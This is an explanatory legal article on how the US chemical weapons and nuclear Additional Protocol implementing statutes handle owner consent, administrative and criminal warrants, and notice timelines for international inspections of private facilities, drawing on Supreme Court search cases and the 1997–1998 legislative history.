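# Warrant and consent procedures in US arms control implementing statutes

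## The two treaties, the two statutes and the search rules they had to satisfy

Two US statutes set the terms on which international arms inspectors enter private property in the United States. The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 covers inspections by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), a treaty body in The Hague. The United States Additional Protocol Implementation Act of 2006 covers visits by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the nuclear inspectorate in Vienna. Both are implementing statutes, domestic laws that give officials the powers a treaty calls for and impose the corresponding duties on private parties.

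Such laws are needed because a treaty binds the US government, which can open its own depots and laboratories to inspectors, but private companies are not parties to the treaty. The Fourth Amendment protects them against unreasonable searches, and no treaty can override that protection. So when the United States promises other countries that inspectors may look inside a private plant, it can keep the promise only with the owner's agreement or through a search procedure that the courts will accept.

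### What the United States agreed to

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. A government's duties cover the weapons and weapons plants it owns as well as those "located in any place under its jurisdiction or control", which includes private land. Each party must declare these within 30 days of the treaty taking effect for it, give inspectors access to them, and destroy them. In the United States, these duties mostly concerned government property, where no private owner had to consent. Article VI brings in private industry. It allows each party to make and use toxic chemicals for peaceful purposes such as farming, medicine and manufacturing, but requires the party to ensure that nobody on its territory uses them for a prohibited purpose, and to accept inspections as a check.

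The convention sorts the chemicals of most concern into three schedules, which Congress copied into the 1998 Act and which are now in the U.S. Code. Schedule 1 holds agents with almost no use outside weapons, such as sarin, VX and sulfur mustard. Schedule 2 covers chemicals with modest commercial uses, such as thiodiglycol, an ink solvent that is also an ingredient of mustard agent. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk, including phosgene, hydrogen cyanide and triethanolamine, which is used in toiletries. A much broader group, the "unscheduled discrete organic chemicals", includes most other carbon compounds. In general, a plant has to report if it makes more than 200 tonnes of these a year, or more than 30 tonnes of one that contains phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine. A site with such reporting duties is called a declared facility, and many declared facilities belong to companies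 with no connection to weapons.

Inspectors from the OPCW's Technical Secretariat make routine inspections of such plants to check their declarations against what is there. These inspections require no suspicion of a violation. A challenge inspection takes place when another treaty party suspects a violation and asks the OPCW to inspect a particular site, declared or not. Most of the differences between US procedures for the two types of inspection depend on whether a violation is suspected.

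Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons must accept IAEA safeguards, a system of accounting and inspection for nuclear material. An Additional Protocol gives the agency more information and wider access than ordinary safeguards do. The United States, as a recognized nuclear-weapon state, had no duty to accept one. In its findings, in the U.S. Code chapter *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty—United States Additional Protocol Implementation*, Congress called US participation "completely voluntary" and hoped that the example would encourage other countries to conclude their own protocols. The United States also kept a national security exclusion, under which it will neither declare nor open to inspection any location, information or activity of direct national security significance.

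IAEA entry under the protocol is called complementary access, which the U.S. Code's *United States Additional Protocol Implementation Act* (2006) defines as the exercise of the agency's access rights under Articles 4 to 6. The IAEA itself requests access, and the protocol has no equivalent of the challenge inspection, in which a rival government names the site.

| Step | Chemical Weapons Convention | US Additional Protocol |
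|---|---|---|
| US signature | January 13, 1993 | June 12, 1998 |
| Senate consent | April 24, 1997 | March 31, 2004 |
| Entry into force for the US | April 29, 1997 | January 6, 2009 |
| Implementing statute | October 21, 1998 | December 18, 2006 |
| Executive order on agency roles | June 25, 1999 | February 4, 2008 |

The order of events matters here. The chemical convention bound the United States for almost 18 months before Congress passed a law on admitting inspectors to private plants, and for more than two years before the president assigned the power to seek warrants. With the protocol the government did things the other way round, and had both the statute and the executive order in place before the treaty took effect. (The 1998 Act also contains a criminal ban on chemical weapons. That ban, and not inspections, was the subject of the Supreme Court's decision in *Bond v. United States*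 in 2014.)

### Warrants for inspectors

The Fourth Amendment forbids "unreasonable searches and seizures" and allows warrants only "upon probable cause". American cities nonetheless sent fire, health and housing inspectors into buildings without warrants for well over a century. In 1959 the Supreme Court upheld, by five votes to four, the conviction of a Baltimore homeowner who had turned a health inspector away. The Court changed its position in two cases decided on June 5, 1967.

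In November 1963, a San Francisco housing inspector on a routine annual visit heard from a building manager that a ground-floor tenant, Camara, was living in space that, according to the inspector, had no permit for residential use. Camara refused entry three times because the inspectors had no warrant, and the city prosecuted him for refusing. In *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the city could not prosecute him for insisting on a warrant. Writing for the majority, Justice White emphasized that an occupant cannot tell whether the law requires the inspection, how far the inspector may go, or whether the inspector has proper authority. Under the old system, an occupant could contest these points only by refusing entry and risking a conviction. White reasoned that a judge could answer those questions beforehand without second-guessing the city's decision to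 inspect the neighborhood.

Camara also argued that a judge should issue a warrant only if the inspector had reason to believe that his particular apartment violated the code. The Court disagreed, and without this half of the ruling, routine arms inspections of unwilling owners would hardly be possible. White reasoned that probable cause depends on the purpose of the search. Police looking for stolen goods may not search a whole city, so they need grounds to believe that the goods are in a particular dwelling. A housing code works only if inspectors look at every building, including those that nobody suspects. They therefore have probable cause if the inspection meets reasonable standards that a legislature or agency has set, based on factors such as the time since the last visit, the type of building or the condition of the area.

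Suppose the OPCW uses a fixed method to pick an Ohio plant from the list of declared facilities. The US government can get an administrative warrant by showing a judge that the plant is on the list and that the method picked it, even though everyone believes the plant is innocent. Now suppose a foreign government alleges that an unlisted warehouse across the road contains nerve agent. To get a criminal search warrant, the US government needs evidence that points to that warehouse.

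White gave three grounds for calling area inspections reasonable: courts and the public had long accepted them, no other method would find hazards such as faulty wiring, and the inspections were neither personal nor aimed at finding evidence of crime. The last two grounds apply fairly well to a routine visit to a chemical plant, but in 1998 foreign inspectors in American factories had no long history of public acceptance. That probably did not make their inspections unreasonable, because the Court was weighing the three factors and did not require each one. It did give Congress a reason to build in more protection than a city housing department would need.

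The companion case, *See v. City of Seattle* (1967), extended the rule to business property. Seattle had convicted a man named See for refusing to let the fire department into his locked warehouse during a citywide canvass, and had given him a suspended fine of $100. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction and held that officials need a warrant procedure before they can compel entry to the parts of a business that are closed to the public. The majority drew on the law of subpoenas, under which an agency's demand for a company's records must be limited, relevant and specific, and the company can go to a judge before it faces a penalty. White saw no reason to give less protection against physical inspections. But he added that businesses may be open to reasonable inspection in many more situations than homes are.

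Justice Clark, who dissented in both cases with two colleagues, thought the new warrants were a pretense. He predicted that clerks would print them in pads of a thousand, with a blank for the street number. He also doubted that owners would keep cooperating once they learned they could refuse, and he cited figures from two cities. In San Francisco, where the law required householders to admit inspectors, fewer than ten refused in a year. In Portland, Oregon, which ran a voluntary home inspection program, people who were at home turned inspectors away on 2,540 of 16,171 calls, or about one in six. The Portland figures are the better guide to a system of consent, but they come from householders facing repair bills, whose incentives differ from those of a chemical company that needs to stay on good terms with its regulators.

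Eleven years later the U.S. Supreme Court applied these rules to a federal program in *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978). On September 11, 1975, an inspector from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had come to Barlow's, Inc., an electrical and plumbing business in Pocatello, Idaho. No one had complained about the firm; it had come up in the agency's selection process. The inspector had no warrant, so the company's president, Bill Barlow, refused to let him into the working areas. The Court ruled five to three for Barlow and struck down the part of the workplace safety act that let inspectors enter without a warrant. The majority left room for exceptions in a few closely regulated trades, such as liquor and firearms.

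The decision is the closest thing to a model for the two arms control statutes. The government could get a warrant without showing that Barlow was breaking any rule, but it had to show that it had chosen his business under a general plan with "specific neutral criteria", such as how workers were distributed across industries in an area and how often each kind of workplace should be inspected. Fixing such criteria in advance prevents inspectors from singling out an owner. The owner can also see from a warrant what the inspector may examine, which the majority thought especially important for documents. OSHA's own court application did not show that it had chosen Barlow's business by neutral criteria, because it mentioned an inspection program without describing it or explaining why the business fell within it.

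The Labor Department had warned that owners would use the delay to hide violations. White answered that an official could get a warrant ex parte, from a judge who hears only the government's side, and come back unannounced. He also expected the great majority of businesses to consent without a warrant, but conceded in a footnote that the ruling might encourage refusals. Justice Stevens, in dissent, raised an objection close to Clark's. The amendment requires probable cause for every warrant, and in his view the majority had approved warrants that lacked it. He would have allowed reasonable inspections without a warrant.

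Stevens's view has not prevailed. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a city rule that let police demand a hotel's guest register on the spot and arrest an owner who refused. The Court held that, absent consent, an emergency or a similar exception, the target of an administrative search must have a chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before facing a penalty. The five-justice majority added that an ex parte warrant would still be sufficient. Both arms control statutes predate the decision, and a procedure that gives owners a right to refuse and requires the government to go to a judge fits well within the 2015 rule.

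### What counts as consent

The government does not need a warrant if the owner validly consents to a search. In *Schneckloth v. Bustamonte* (1973), the leading case on valid consent, a police officer stopped a car for a burned-out headlight and asked a passenger whether he could search it. The passenger replied "Sure, go ahead", and police found stolen checks under the rear seat. The U.S. Supreme Court held that consent must be voluntary, free of open or implied threats or pressure, and that a court must consider all the circumstances in judging this. Knowing that one may refuse counts in favor of voluntariness, but the government does not have to prove that the person knew.

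Giving way to authority is not consent. In *Bumper v. North Carolina* (1968), a woman let officers search after one of them told her that he had a warrant. The Supreme Court held that there could be no consent in those circumstances. Oregon State University's *Exceptions to the Warrants Rule* reprints the key passage of the decision.

This second rule is especially important for treaty inspections because federal officials who arrive with a foreign inspection team and a treaty very much appear to have a legal right to enter. If they tell a plant manager that entry must be allowed under the treaty, a court could well find that the manager's agreement was not valid consent. Congress reduced this risk by writing the owner's right to refuse into the 1998 Act. It also barred the government from requiring anyone to waive a constitutional right, for any purpose connected with the convention, as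 a condition of receiving a federal contract or benefit.

### Which agency does what

The convention requires each party to name a national authority as its point of contact with the OPCW. The State Department is the US National Authority, and the Secretary of State is its director. The U.S. Code's *Inspections* provisions (1998) prohibit any OPCW inspection in the country without the National Authority's authorization. The National Authority coordinates with a group that includes the Commerce, Defense and Energy departments and the Attorney General.

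Private companies deal mainly with Commerce. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) notifies the sites, seeks their consent and escorts the inspectors. President Clinton's 1999 Executive Order 13128 authorizes Commerce to obtain and execute warrants for facilities covered by its chemical weapons regulations.

An FBI special agent must accompany every OPCW team, except at the plants where the United States destroyed its own chemical weapons. This requirement fits a little awkwardly with the idea in *Camara* that routine inspections are not a search for evidence of crime. The agent's purpose is more probably to watch the inspectors, since Congress asked in the same Act for annual reports on possible industrial espionage and misconduct by members of inspection teams. No employee of OSHA or the Environmental Protection Agency may accompany an OPCW team, and the 2006 Act has a similar bar for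 privately owned or operated nuclear locations that also covers mine safety officials. Presumably Congress wanted to assure owners that admitting treaty inspectors would not mean also admitting the regulators they deal with every day.

More agencies share the work on the nuclear side. President George W. Bush's Executive Order 13458, issued in 2008, directs State, Defense, Commerce, Energy, the Attorney General and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to issue and enforce the rules the protocol requires. The commission handles the civilian reactors and fuel plants it licenses, and Energy handles its own laboratories and contractors. Commerce covers other private locations and can again seek warrants, with the Attorney General's help if necessary.

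### Consent, refusal, warrant

Both statutes follow the same basic sequence, which the Court outlined in 1967 when it suggested that inspectors should normally seek a warrant only after an owner refuses entry. The government must first ask the owner, operator, occupant or agent in charge for consent. If that person agrees, the inspection goes ahead without a warrant. That person may also refuse, in the words of the 1998 Act, "for any reason or no reason". The government can then apply to a federal judge for a warrant, normally ex parte. It seeks an administrative warrant for a routine chemical inspection or for complementary access, and needs a criminal search warrant for a challenge inspection.

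## Why Congress chose consent and warrants over warrantless entry

In the late 1980s, lawyers began to argue about whether arms inspections would require warrants. *Barlow's* had established that inspecting a business ordinarily requires one, but the Supreme Court recognized exceptions. Supporters of strict verification thought one of these might cover treaty inspectors, while opponents of the Chemical Weapons Convention thought none did. The argument lasted about ten years and ended in a compromise statute.

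*Arms Control Inspection* (1988), by the law professor David Koplow, was an early survey of how possible verification procedures compared with the Fourth Amendment. It appeared soon after the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to let each other's inspectors visit missile sites. Koplow concluded that the government could carry out many of the procedures, that some would need a warrant, and that others would be unconstitutional in any form. He advised negotiators to take the amendment into account from the start when drafting future treaties. The drafters of the chemical convention later took a similar approach in their rules for challenge inspections, which require a country to give the greatest access it can but let it take account of its constitutional limits on searches. That clause left the United States free to require warrants but did not settle whether they were constitutionally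 necessary.

### The exception for closely regulated industries

The best argument for entry without a warrant relied on an exception the Supreme Court had developed in four cases on closely regulated industries. In *Colonnade Catering Corp. v. United States* (1970), federal agents had broken the lock on a caterer's liquor storeroom after the company's president refused to open it. The caterer won only because the law punished refusal with a fine and did not authorize force. The Court accepted that Congress had wide power to set inspection rules for the liquor trade, which governments had long supervised.

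Two years later, in *United States v. Biswell*, the Court approved a warrantless search of a pawnbroker's gun storeroom. A licensed gun dealer knows that inspectors will come, and a dealer with advance warning could move illegal weapons before they arrived. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), the Court applied the exception to a Wisconsin stone quarry. Federal law required several inspections of each mine every year, so operators could expect them. If an operator refused entry, the Labor Department could not force its way in and had to seek a court order.

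In the fourth case, *New York v. Burger* (1987), police officers had searched a Brooklyn junkyard without a warrant and found stolen vehicles. The Court upheld the search by six votes to three and set out a three-part test for warrantless inspections of businesses in closely regulated industries. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the business, the inspections must be necessary to make the regulation work, and the inspection program must be an adequate substitute for a warrant. To meet the third requirement, the law must give owners notice that they are subject to inspections of a defined scope, and it must limit the inspectors' discretion.

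Edward Tanzman, who had also written about warrantless arms inspections in 1988, relied on this exception in a 1994 paper with the law professor Barry Kellman. Roger Pilon, a constitutional scholar at the libertarian Cato Institute, quoted the paper at length when he testified against the convention before a Senate subcommittee in 1996. Tanzman argued that detailed inspection rules in a statute serve much of the purpose of a warrant, because they tell the owner in advance what inspectors may do. The convention has very detailed rules, so on this reasoning its inspections needed warrants less than most do. Tanzman admitted some irony in a doctrine that better protects an industry's privacy the more regularly the government intrudes on it.

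The argument for warrantless entry works fairly well for companies that make Schedule 1 agents. There are few of them, and anyone who handles chemicals that can kill large numbers of people should expect official scrutiny. The argument is much weaker for the rest of the industry. The reporting rules also cover makers of ink solvent, toiletry ingredients and bulk organic chemicals, and the congressional Office of Technology Assessment thought that as many as 10,000 US sites might qualify for inspection. These companies share a treaty obligation more than a line of business. They are all subject to environmental and workplace safety laws, but so are most other manufacturers, and in *Barlow's* the Court had refused to treat such general regulation as enough to justify warrantless inspection.

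Supporters could reply that the convention's declarations, records and inspections make the industry closely regulated. Pilon objected that this lets agencies "bootstrap themselves out of the Fourth Amendment". He has a point. If a new inspection program can supply the close regulation that excuses its own lack of warrants, Congress can exempt any industry from the warrant requirement by regulating it heavily enough. But the objection applies at least as much to the Court's doctrine as to the convention, because the justices had said in *Dewey* that regulation need not be long-standing to count, as long as it is thorough and regular.

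The Court took a narrower view in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* in 2015, when the city defended its hotel register rule partly by arguing that hotels are closely regulated. Justice Sotomayor's majority opinion said the Court had only ever put four industries in that category: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. Hotels need licenses, pay special taxes and follow sanitary rules, but she reasoned that if this were enough, almost every business would fall within the exception. She also found that nothing about running a hotel posed "a clear and significant risk to the public welfare". Justice Scalia wrote in dissent that lower courts had applied the exception to many other businesses, including pharmacies, nursing homes and rabbit dealers.

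A government lawyer defending warrantless chemical inspections today would therefore stress danger to the public. A court might well accept that argument for a plant that makes phosgene, where the danger is real, but extending it to every declared facility would be much harder. Although Congress could not have known this in 1998, a statute that relied on the exception would now be somewhat vulnerable to challenge.

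Even a business in one of the four recognized industries can object that warrantless inspections are unnecessary. Surprise mattered so much in *Biswell* and *Burger* because guns and stolen car parts can disappear within the hour. Under the convention, however, the OPCW notifies the US government before a team arrives, and for a routine inspection the government is supposed to notify the plant within six hours if possible. Officials therefore normally have time to apply to a judge for a warrant. Since the judge can hear them ex parte, the application need not give the owner any further warning.

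The convention does better on the requirement of a substitute for a warrant, at least for routine inspections. The OPCW uses random selection with fixed weightings to choose among plants that handle Schedule 3 chemicals, so an inspector has almost no chance to single anyone out. However, John Yoo, a law professor whose analysis Pilon had read and largely endorsed, divided the *Burger* test into five factors and, on Pilon's account, found that the convention probably failed three of them. That finding seems harsh for random visits to declared plants but right for challenge inspections, which follow no schedule and can reach any location in the country, including places that belong to no regulated industry.

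### Special needs and national security

Courts also excuse the lack of a warrant when the government has a "special need" apart from ordinary law enforcement and requiring a warrant would be impracticable. They then weigh the public need against the loss of privacy. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court used this approach to allow drug and alcohol tests of railroad workers after accidents, partly because drugs and alcohol leave the bloodstream while officials seek a warrant.

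Treaty verification looks like a special need of this kind. Kellman argued similarly in the 1994 paper that inspections were mainly meant to confirm that companies were not making weapons, and he expected courts to tolerate more intrusion when nobody faced criminal charges. The Court had already rejected the general form of that argument in *Camara*, where it found it odd to give innocent people less protection against searches than suspects. The special needs cases weaken that objection but do not eliminate it. The government would still have to show that getting a warrant is impracticable, even though a foreign organization announces the inspections in advance. The presence of an FBI agent on every visit would also hurt its case.

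On April 15, 1997, nine days before the Senate voted on the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Supreme Court decided *Chandler v. Miller*, striking down by eight votes to one a Georgia law that required candidates for state office to pass a drug test. Georgia had shown no real drug problem among its candidates, and the justices held that a symbolic purpose was not a special need. Chemical weapons are a much more serious matter, but the decision made it risky to rely on the special needs exception for the treaty.

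National security offered limited support for warrantless entry. In 1972 the Court had held, without a dissent, that the president needed a warrant to wiretap domestic groups even when he considered them a threat to national security. It left open the question of foreign powers and their agents, but an American company that makes solvents is neither. The two sides largely agreed on a looser argument, that judges hesitate to interfere in foreign affairs. Tanzman thought judicial interference unlikely for that reason, and Pilon allowed that the Court might be especially deferential. But this was only a guess about how judges would behave, and officials would have had to rely on it while an inspection team waited at the gate.

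### The critics and their remedy

Pilon's objections went beyond the convention. He called the closely regulated exception "pernicious to the core" and read the Fourth Amendment as allowing a search only when a disinterested party has found particular facts that justify it. Nobody has particular facts against a plant that a computer picked at random, so Pilon's rule would forbid administrative warrants as well as warrantless entry. The Supreme Court had rejected that position thirty years earlier in *Camara*. Pilon was arguing about what the amendment ought to mean. His testimony was much more cautious about predicting what the courts would do.

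According to Pilon, Yoo thought it "unclear" whether the Court would hold that the inspections fell under an exception, though he gave reasons for doubting it. His more distinctive objection rested on the Appointments Clause, which governs how the president, the courts and department heads choose federal officers. He argued that if people who exercise federal power must answer to the American public, an official of an international body cannot search an American factory under federal authority. As a remedy, he suggested that Congress could require a federal judge to issue a warrant before each search.

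Before the Senate voted, Pilon, a critic of the convention, had already suggested the design that Congress later adopted, but he was not satisfied with it. He thought the convention could achieve less the more it respected the Constitution. He predicted that a warrant requirement would change the inspection system so much that other countries might want to renegotiate, or would copy the requirement and make inspections useless to the United States.

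Pilon's worry looks misplaced for routine inspections. To get an administrative warrant, the government must show that it followed the selection rules, which it should be able to do in every proper case, so the requirement mostly adds some paperwork and a few hours. If another country copied the procedure faithfully, American inspectors would lose very little. The worry is more serious for challenge inspections, where a judge might refuse to issue the warrant.

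Other critics added to the pressure. Robert Bork, a former federal judge, warned of problems under the Fourth Amendment and the Fifth, which forbids the government to take property without compensation. The law professor Ronald Rotunda published a constitutional critique of the convention in 1998, after the Senate had consented to it.

### Conditions 12 and 28

The convention forbids reservations to its articles, so the Senate could not exempt the United States from some of the inspections without provoking a dispute with the other parties. But it could tell the president how to carry them out at home. On April 24, the U.S. Senate (1997) adopted a resolution that attached 28 conditions to its consent and made them binding on the president. Jesse Helms of North Carolina, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee and opposed the convention, had submitted the resolution a week earlier, and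 senators amended it on the floor.

The Senate vote on the convention was 74 to 26, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) Ratification* (1997). A treaty needs two-thirds of the senators present, so the 45 Democrats, who all voted in favor, needed at least 22 Republicans to join them, and 29 did. Republicans who were willing to support the convention with safeguards were therefore in a strong position to ask for them.

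Condition 12 states that nothing in the convention requires or authorizes the United States to do anything its Constitution prohibits, "as interpreted by the United States". The first part changed little, because a treaty cannot override the Constitution. The quoted phrase was aimed at other countries and means that, at least as far as the Senate is concerned, the US government's view prevails if it and the OPCW disagree about what the Fourth Amendment allows.

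The important condition for owners was Condition 28, which required the president to certify, before the United States could formally ratify, that it would obtain a warrant whenever an owner withheld consent. For a routine inspection of a declared facility, the warrant would be an administrative search warrant from a magistrate judge. For a challenge inspection, it would be a criminal search warrant, based on probable cause and describing in detail the place to be searched and what officials might seize.

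President Clinton's *Message to the Congress on the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997) gave the certification the next day, in words almost identical to the Senate's. The convention took effect for the United States four days later. From then on, the executive branch was committed to warrants, and the argument about exceptions had little practical importance for chemical inspections.

The Senate set a stricter standard for challenge inspections than the Supreme Court had required. *Barlow's* had allowed an agency to justify an administrative warrant with either neutral criteria or specific evidence of a violation, and lower courts have generally asked for less of this evidence than they would for a criminal warrant. The Senate could have applied this intermediate standard to challenge inspections, which would have left judges some room to act on a credible foreign allegation. It chose the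 criminal standard, presumably because many of its members most feared an accusation from a hostile government.

The condition bound the president, but a statute was also needed to specify what an application to a judge should contain and to give owners a remedy if an inspection went wrong.

### What happened to S. 610

The Clinton administration already had a bill, the U.S. Senate's *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1997* (1997), better known as S. 610. Senator Richard Lugar introduced it on behalf of himself and Joseph Biden on April 17, the day Helms submitted his resolution and a week before Condition 28. Lugar introduced the bill "by request", the usual phrase for a text that comes from the executive branch.

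The bill did provide for consent and warrants. Even the administration was no longer openly proposing to send inspectors in without them. But the warrants in S. 610 would have protected owners very little. Officials had to ask for consent and could seek a warrant before or after asking, though no provision said that they had to get one if the owner refused. A single standard covered every type of inspection. The official who issued warrants had to do so "promptly" once the government swore that

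- the convention was in force,
- the site was subject to that type of inspection,
- the government had followed the right procedures, and
- the inspection would be reasonable and stay within its limits.

The second point was nearly automatic for a challenge inspection, since the convention allows such inspections almost anywhere. The government had to give the official the accusing country's evidence or reasons, but the official did not have to find them convincing. This comes close to the rubber stamp that Justice Clark predicted in 1967.

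The bill also made it unlawful to "fail or refuse to permit entry or inspection". An owner who did so could face a civil penalty of up to $25,000 a day and, if they did so knowingly, up to two years in prison. Read literally, the provision would have punished people for insisting on a warrant, which *Camara* forbids. At a Judiciary Committee hearing on May 13, which Senator Patrick Leahy recounted in the Congressional Record (1997), a Justice Department witness conceded that the section was inelegant and did not reflect the process in the ratification conditions.

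Section 406(c) also barred courts from issuing an injunction or any other order that would limit the OPCW's ability to carry out inspections or US agencies' ability to assist them. An owner who believed that an inspection was unconstitutional could not have asked a judge to stop it. Because warrants were issued ex parte and refusal was illegal, the owner's first real chance to make that argument might have come as a defendant.

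Tanzman had proposed a similar ban in 1994 because inspections run to a tight international timetable, and a court order that delayed one by a week could put the United States in breach. In exchange, he would have let owners sue for money afterward. He pointed out that Congress had blocked court interference before when the public had a strong interest in an uninterrupted policy, and cited cases about income tax collection.

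Pilon mocked the comparison, and it is a weak one. A taxpayer who pays under protest and wins gets the money back, but a company whose secret process has reached a competitor cannot get the secret back, and damages for it are hard to calculate. S. 610 also took up only half of Tanzman's bargain, since it barred injunctions but set up no scheme to compensate the owner.

The Judiciary Committee replaced the whole text. Its substitute, still called the *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1997*, passed the Senate on May 23 without objection or a roll call, 36 days after Lugar introduced the original. The substitute dropped the injunction bar, and its section 503 instead let anyone subject to a search sue to challenge the Act's constitutionality. In the year of enactment and the next two years, trial courts had to give these cases priority over nearly all other civil business, and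 any appeal went straight to the full court of appeals. Congress enacted the law in 1998, so these expedited procedures lasted until the end of 2000, but the right to sue has no expiry date.

The text that the U.S. Congress (1998) eventually enacted differs from the administration's bill on most of the points that had worried the critics.

| | S. 610 as introduced, April 1997 | The 1998 Act |
|---|---|---|
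| Owner's right to refuse | Not stated | May refuse "for any reason or no reason" |
| Warrant after a refusal | Government "may seek" one | Government "shall first obtain" one |
| Routine inspection | Sworn statement on four points | Sworn statement on eight points, including how the OPCW chose the site |
| Challenge inspection | Same four points | Criminal search warrant based on probable cause |
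| Blocking an inspection | Unlawful; up to two years in prison | Unlawful if willful and if the Act authorizes the inspection; up to one year |
| Injunctions against inspections | Barred | No bar; fast track for constitutional challenges |
| Compensation for lost secrets | None | Owner can sue the United States |
| Agency subpoenas | Allowed | Not included |
| Refusal by the president | Not provided for | Allowed on national security grounds |

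The compensation scheme was generous. Once a company makes an initial case that an inspector's conduct led to the unauthorized disclosure or taking of its proprietary information, the government has to disprove the claim. Leahy noted that proving a negative is difficult and said he hoped the scheme would not become "a surer bet than the lottery". Senator Dianne Feinstein thought an injured company should pursue the spy, or the foreign firm that used the secret, before turning to American taxpayers.

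The bill took another 17 months to get through the House. A House bill of the same name, introduced on May 14, 1997, did not advance, as ProPublica's *H.R.1590* (1997) records. Congress then attached chemical weapons provisions to a bill sanctioning foreign suppliers of Iran's missile program. The Jewish Virtual Library's *Iran Missile Proliferation Sanctions Act of 1997* gives the final votes as 90 to 4 in the Senate and 392 to 22 in the House. Clinton vetoed the bill on June 23, 1998, because he objected to the sanctions. In October, congressional leaders put S. 610 into a large spending law for the coming fiscal year as Division I.

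Congress passed the text without amending it, as the Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2003) explains, and the two chambers never held a conference on it. As a result, drafting errors remain in the 1998 Act. One section still refers to the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1997, which does not exist. The section on warrants requires the government to act after giving notice under "subsection (b)", but that section's subsection (b) covers routine inspections, and the notice rules are in the section before.

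Biden and Feinstein had both supported the Senate bill while hoping to change parts of it before it became law, but without a conference they had no chance to do so.

### What each side got

Owners and the senators who spoke for them got much of what they wanted. The statute explicitly states the right to refuse, so nobody has to infer it from court decisions. Companies also got a claim for lost trade secrets. Senator Pete Domenici told the Senate that the probable cause requirement would protect companies and federal installations from frivolous challenge inspections.

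Supporters of the convention got a procedure for routine inspections that should rarely fail. The judge must issue the warrant promptly once the sworn statement covers the required points, and an owner who then blocks the inspectors faces penalties. Because the procedure does not rely on any exception to the warrant requirement, later decisions such as *Patel* have not threatened it. Supporters gave up faster entry, but this mattered little because the OPCW gives advance notice of inspections.

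They gave up much more on challenge inspections. Besides the criminal warrant, the Act lets the president deny any inspection that he decides may threaten national security. This power isn't a protection for private owners as such, since the president could use it to stop an inspection that the owner had welcomed and a judge had approved. Biden told the Senate that with few exceptions a denial would violate the convention, and that the mere existence of the power would encourage others to do the same. He was sure that China would use the precedent.

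*Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology, accused legislators of trying to weaken the verification rules of a treaty that the United States had spent two decades negotiating. The Congressional Research Service (2002) reported that the convention's supporters thought blocking a challenge inspection would violate one of the convention's basic premises, and feared that the convention would lose force if other countries adopted similar provisions. Some supporters wanted Congress to correct the Act with new legislation, but nobody had introduced any by July 2003, nearly five years after the Act became law.

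## Notice and the request for consent under the chemical weapons statute

A routine inspection begins when the OPCW's Technical Secretariat tells the State Department, acting as US National Authority, which site it wants to visit and when its team will arrive. The State Department notifies the company, which then has four hours to answer BIS's request for consent.

Only some declared facilities can receive such a notice. *Initial and Routine Inspections of Declared Facilities*, part 716 of the Bureau of Industry and Security's chemical weapons regulations, makes every declared Schedule 1 facility subject to inspection. A Schedule 2 site is subject to inspection only if it handles more than ten times the declaration threshold. For thiodiglycol, a solvent used in inks, the inspection threshold is 10 metric tons a year. A site that makes Schedule 3 or unscheduled chemicals is subject to inspection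 only if it produces more than 200 metric tons a year.

### What the owner learns

The U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse* title requires written notice both to the owner and to the operator, occupant or agent in charge. These can be different companies, so Commerce changed its declaration forms to collect telephone and fax numbers for each. The National Authority must send the notice within six hours of hearing from the OPCW "or as soon as possible thereafter", so six hours is more a target than a strict limit. BIS separately contacts the person listed as the inspection contact in the site's declaration. If officials cannot deliver the notice, BIS or the FBI may post it at the site.

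The notice must include the information the OPCW has supplied about the type of inspection, the reason for choosing the site, the dates and times, and the inspectors' names and titles. In *Camara*, Justice White worried that an occupant facing an inspector at the door could not check points of this kind. Under the chemical weapons statute, the owner gets some of this information in writing before the team arrives, although it comes from the officials who want to enter rather than a judge.

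The owner may receive the inspection mandate, the OPCW's instructions to the team for that particular inspection, late or not at all. The Bureau of Export Administration (now BIS) explained in its December 1999 *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations* that US officials receive the mandate only when the inspectors land at Washington Dulles airport. The convention then gives the officials 12 hours to get the team to the site. The bureau planned to forward the mandate to the owner if it could, but warned that the inspectors might arrive first.

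An owner therefore normally decides whether to consent without seeing the inspectors' instructions. This matters less because the regulations state the purpose of each kind of inspection in advance. At a Schedule 2 site, for example, inspectors check that the plant is not making undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals, that its declarations are accurate, and that nobody has diverted its chemicals to weapons.

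### Four hours to answer

In its message, BIS asks whether the site consents and whether it wants help from an advance team of officials. The team usually reaches the area a day or two after the OPCW's notification and helps the site prepare, free of charge. The four hours run from when the site receives the message, and part 716 makes no exception for nights or weekends.

The deadline for consent comes from the regulations, not the statute. A company that agrees after it passes has still consented, so BIS would no longer need a warrant. Missing the deadline carries no penalty of its own and leads only to a warrant application.

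When BIS revised its rules, one company proposed avoiding the rush by adding a box to the annual declaration form where an owner could consent to future inspections, with or without an expiry date. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2006) rejected the idea because it read the Act conservatively, as requiring actual consent after notification and before every inspection. Obtaining consent each time takes some time, but the government never has to defend a search based on consent given months earlier.

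### How much time remains for a warrant

If the State Department takes its full six hours and whoever is in charge of the site takes the full four hours allowed to answer the request for consent, ten hours will pass before BIS asks a judge for a warrant. The time left after that depends on which schedule of chemicals the inspection concerns.

| Type of site | Minimum notice from the OPCW | Left after ten hours | Maximum length of inspection |
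|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1, first inspection | 72 hours before the team lands in the US | 62 hours, plus travel to the site | None fixed |
| Schedule 1, routine inspection | 24 hours before the team lands in the US | 14 hours, plus travel to the site | Estimated in the facility agreement |
| Schedule 2 | 48 hours before the team reaches the site | 38 hours | 96 hours |
| Schedule 3 or unscheduled chemicals | 120 hours before the team reaches the site | 110 hours | 24 hours |

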